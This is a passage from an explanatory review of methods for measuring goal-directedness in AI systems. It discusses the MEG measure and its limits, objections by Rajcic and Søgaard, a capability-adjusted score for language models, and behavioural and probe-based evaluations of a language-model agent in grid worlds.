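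MEG is provably zero for any goal the system can't affect, so a thermostat with a cut wire scores zero for keeping the room warm. That improves on the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, under which a thermostat with a useless switch still qualified as a good regulator if the room happened to stay warm. But MEG doesn't separate agents from devices. An ordinary thermostat scores the full 0.69 at each step for keeping the room at 2 or 3 degrees, and so does the timer in its undisturbed cycle. MEG tests whether a goal explains the behavior better than chance, whereas Orseau and colleagues test the goal against a rule, which explains the thermostat equally well.

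In an experiment on a grid with a cliff, MEG for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 as the goal region grew from one square to four, although the policy was optimal each time. Achieving an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it, because many policies achieve it. When the researchers instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicts this better than the true goal does.

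Measuring MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of the system's behavior isn't enough. The result depends on the chosen variables. With a rich enough set of goals, any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes is pointless. MEG also covers only the situations a system normally meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring it again after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, which might separate real goals from ones that fit the system's behavior only under its usual conditions.

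#### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the mouse's grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random works as well as any other policy. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases are less damaging than they seem, because if every policy does equally well, MEG is zero for all of them, and one can read that as a lack of evidence for the goal.

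Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Similarly, the thermostat's behavior is optimal both for staying at 2 or 3 degrees and for never falling below 2 while using as little heat as possible. Observing the system in new situations can distinguish some of these goals, but someone has to think of the alternatives first. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each choose a direction while taking account of the other's choice. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and the game-theoretic methods for resolving it become exponentially slower as the number of decisions grows.

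#### Willingness and ability

A system may also fail at a goal because it can't reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent with the best it could do given its own abilities. If R is its average return, R₀ that of random behaviour and R_c the return it would get by making full use of its abilities, then

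goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

If random behaviour would earn 10 points, full use of an agent's abilities would earn 20, and the agent earned 16, its goal-directedness would be 0.6. The researchers estimated R_c, the score for full use of abilities, by testing language models on parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a noisy measuring tool. Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, had a goal-directedness below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that encouraged the models helped only a little.

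*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to the environment with an examination of the system's internals. The agent, the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, sees a whole grid as text and moves one step at a time towards a goal square. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. The model's weights were frozen, so it adapted to each new layout by reading the grid. Kenton and colleagues' definition is weakest on this kind of adaptation.

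Other changes revealed behaviour that the stated goal doesn't explain. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal, it collected a useless key that lay on one of them in 67% of runs. It succeeded in 71% of runs, against 76% on the same grid without the key. This behaviour would not have been visible in the runs with the door, where the agent needed the key.

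Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that decode information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, along with plans several moves long. After the model reasoned in text about its next move, its activity held less of the map and the longer plans and more about the immediate move. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map, even in some cases where the moves were wrong for the real grid.

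This addresses the agent structure problem more directly than a behaviour score can, because it finds something like a world model and a plan in the system itself. But a probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule that out, a researcher has to change the encoded map and see whether the moves change with it. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. That work found an internal representation of the board that affected the network's output.
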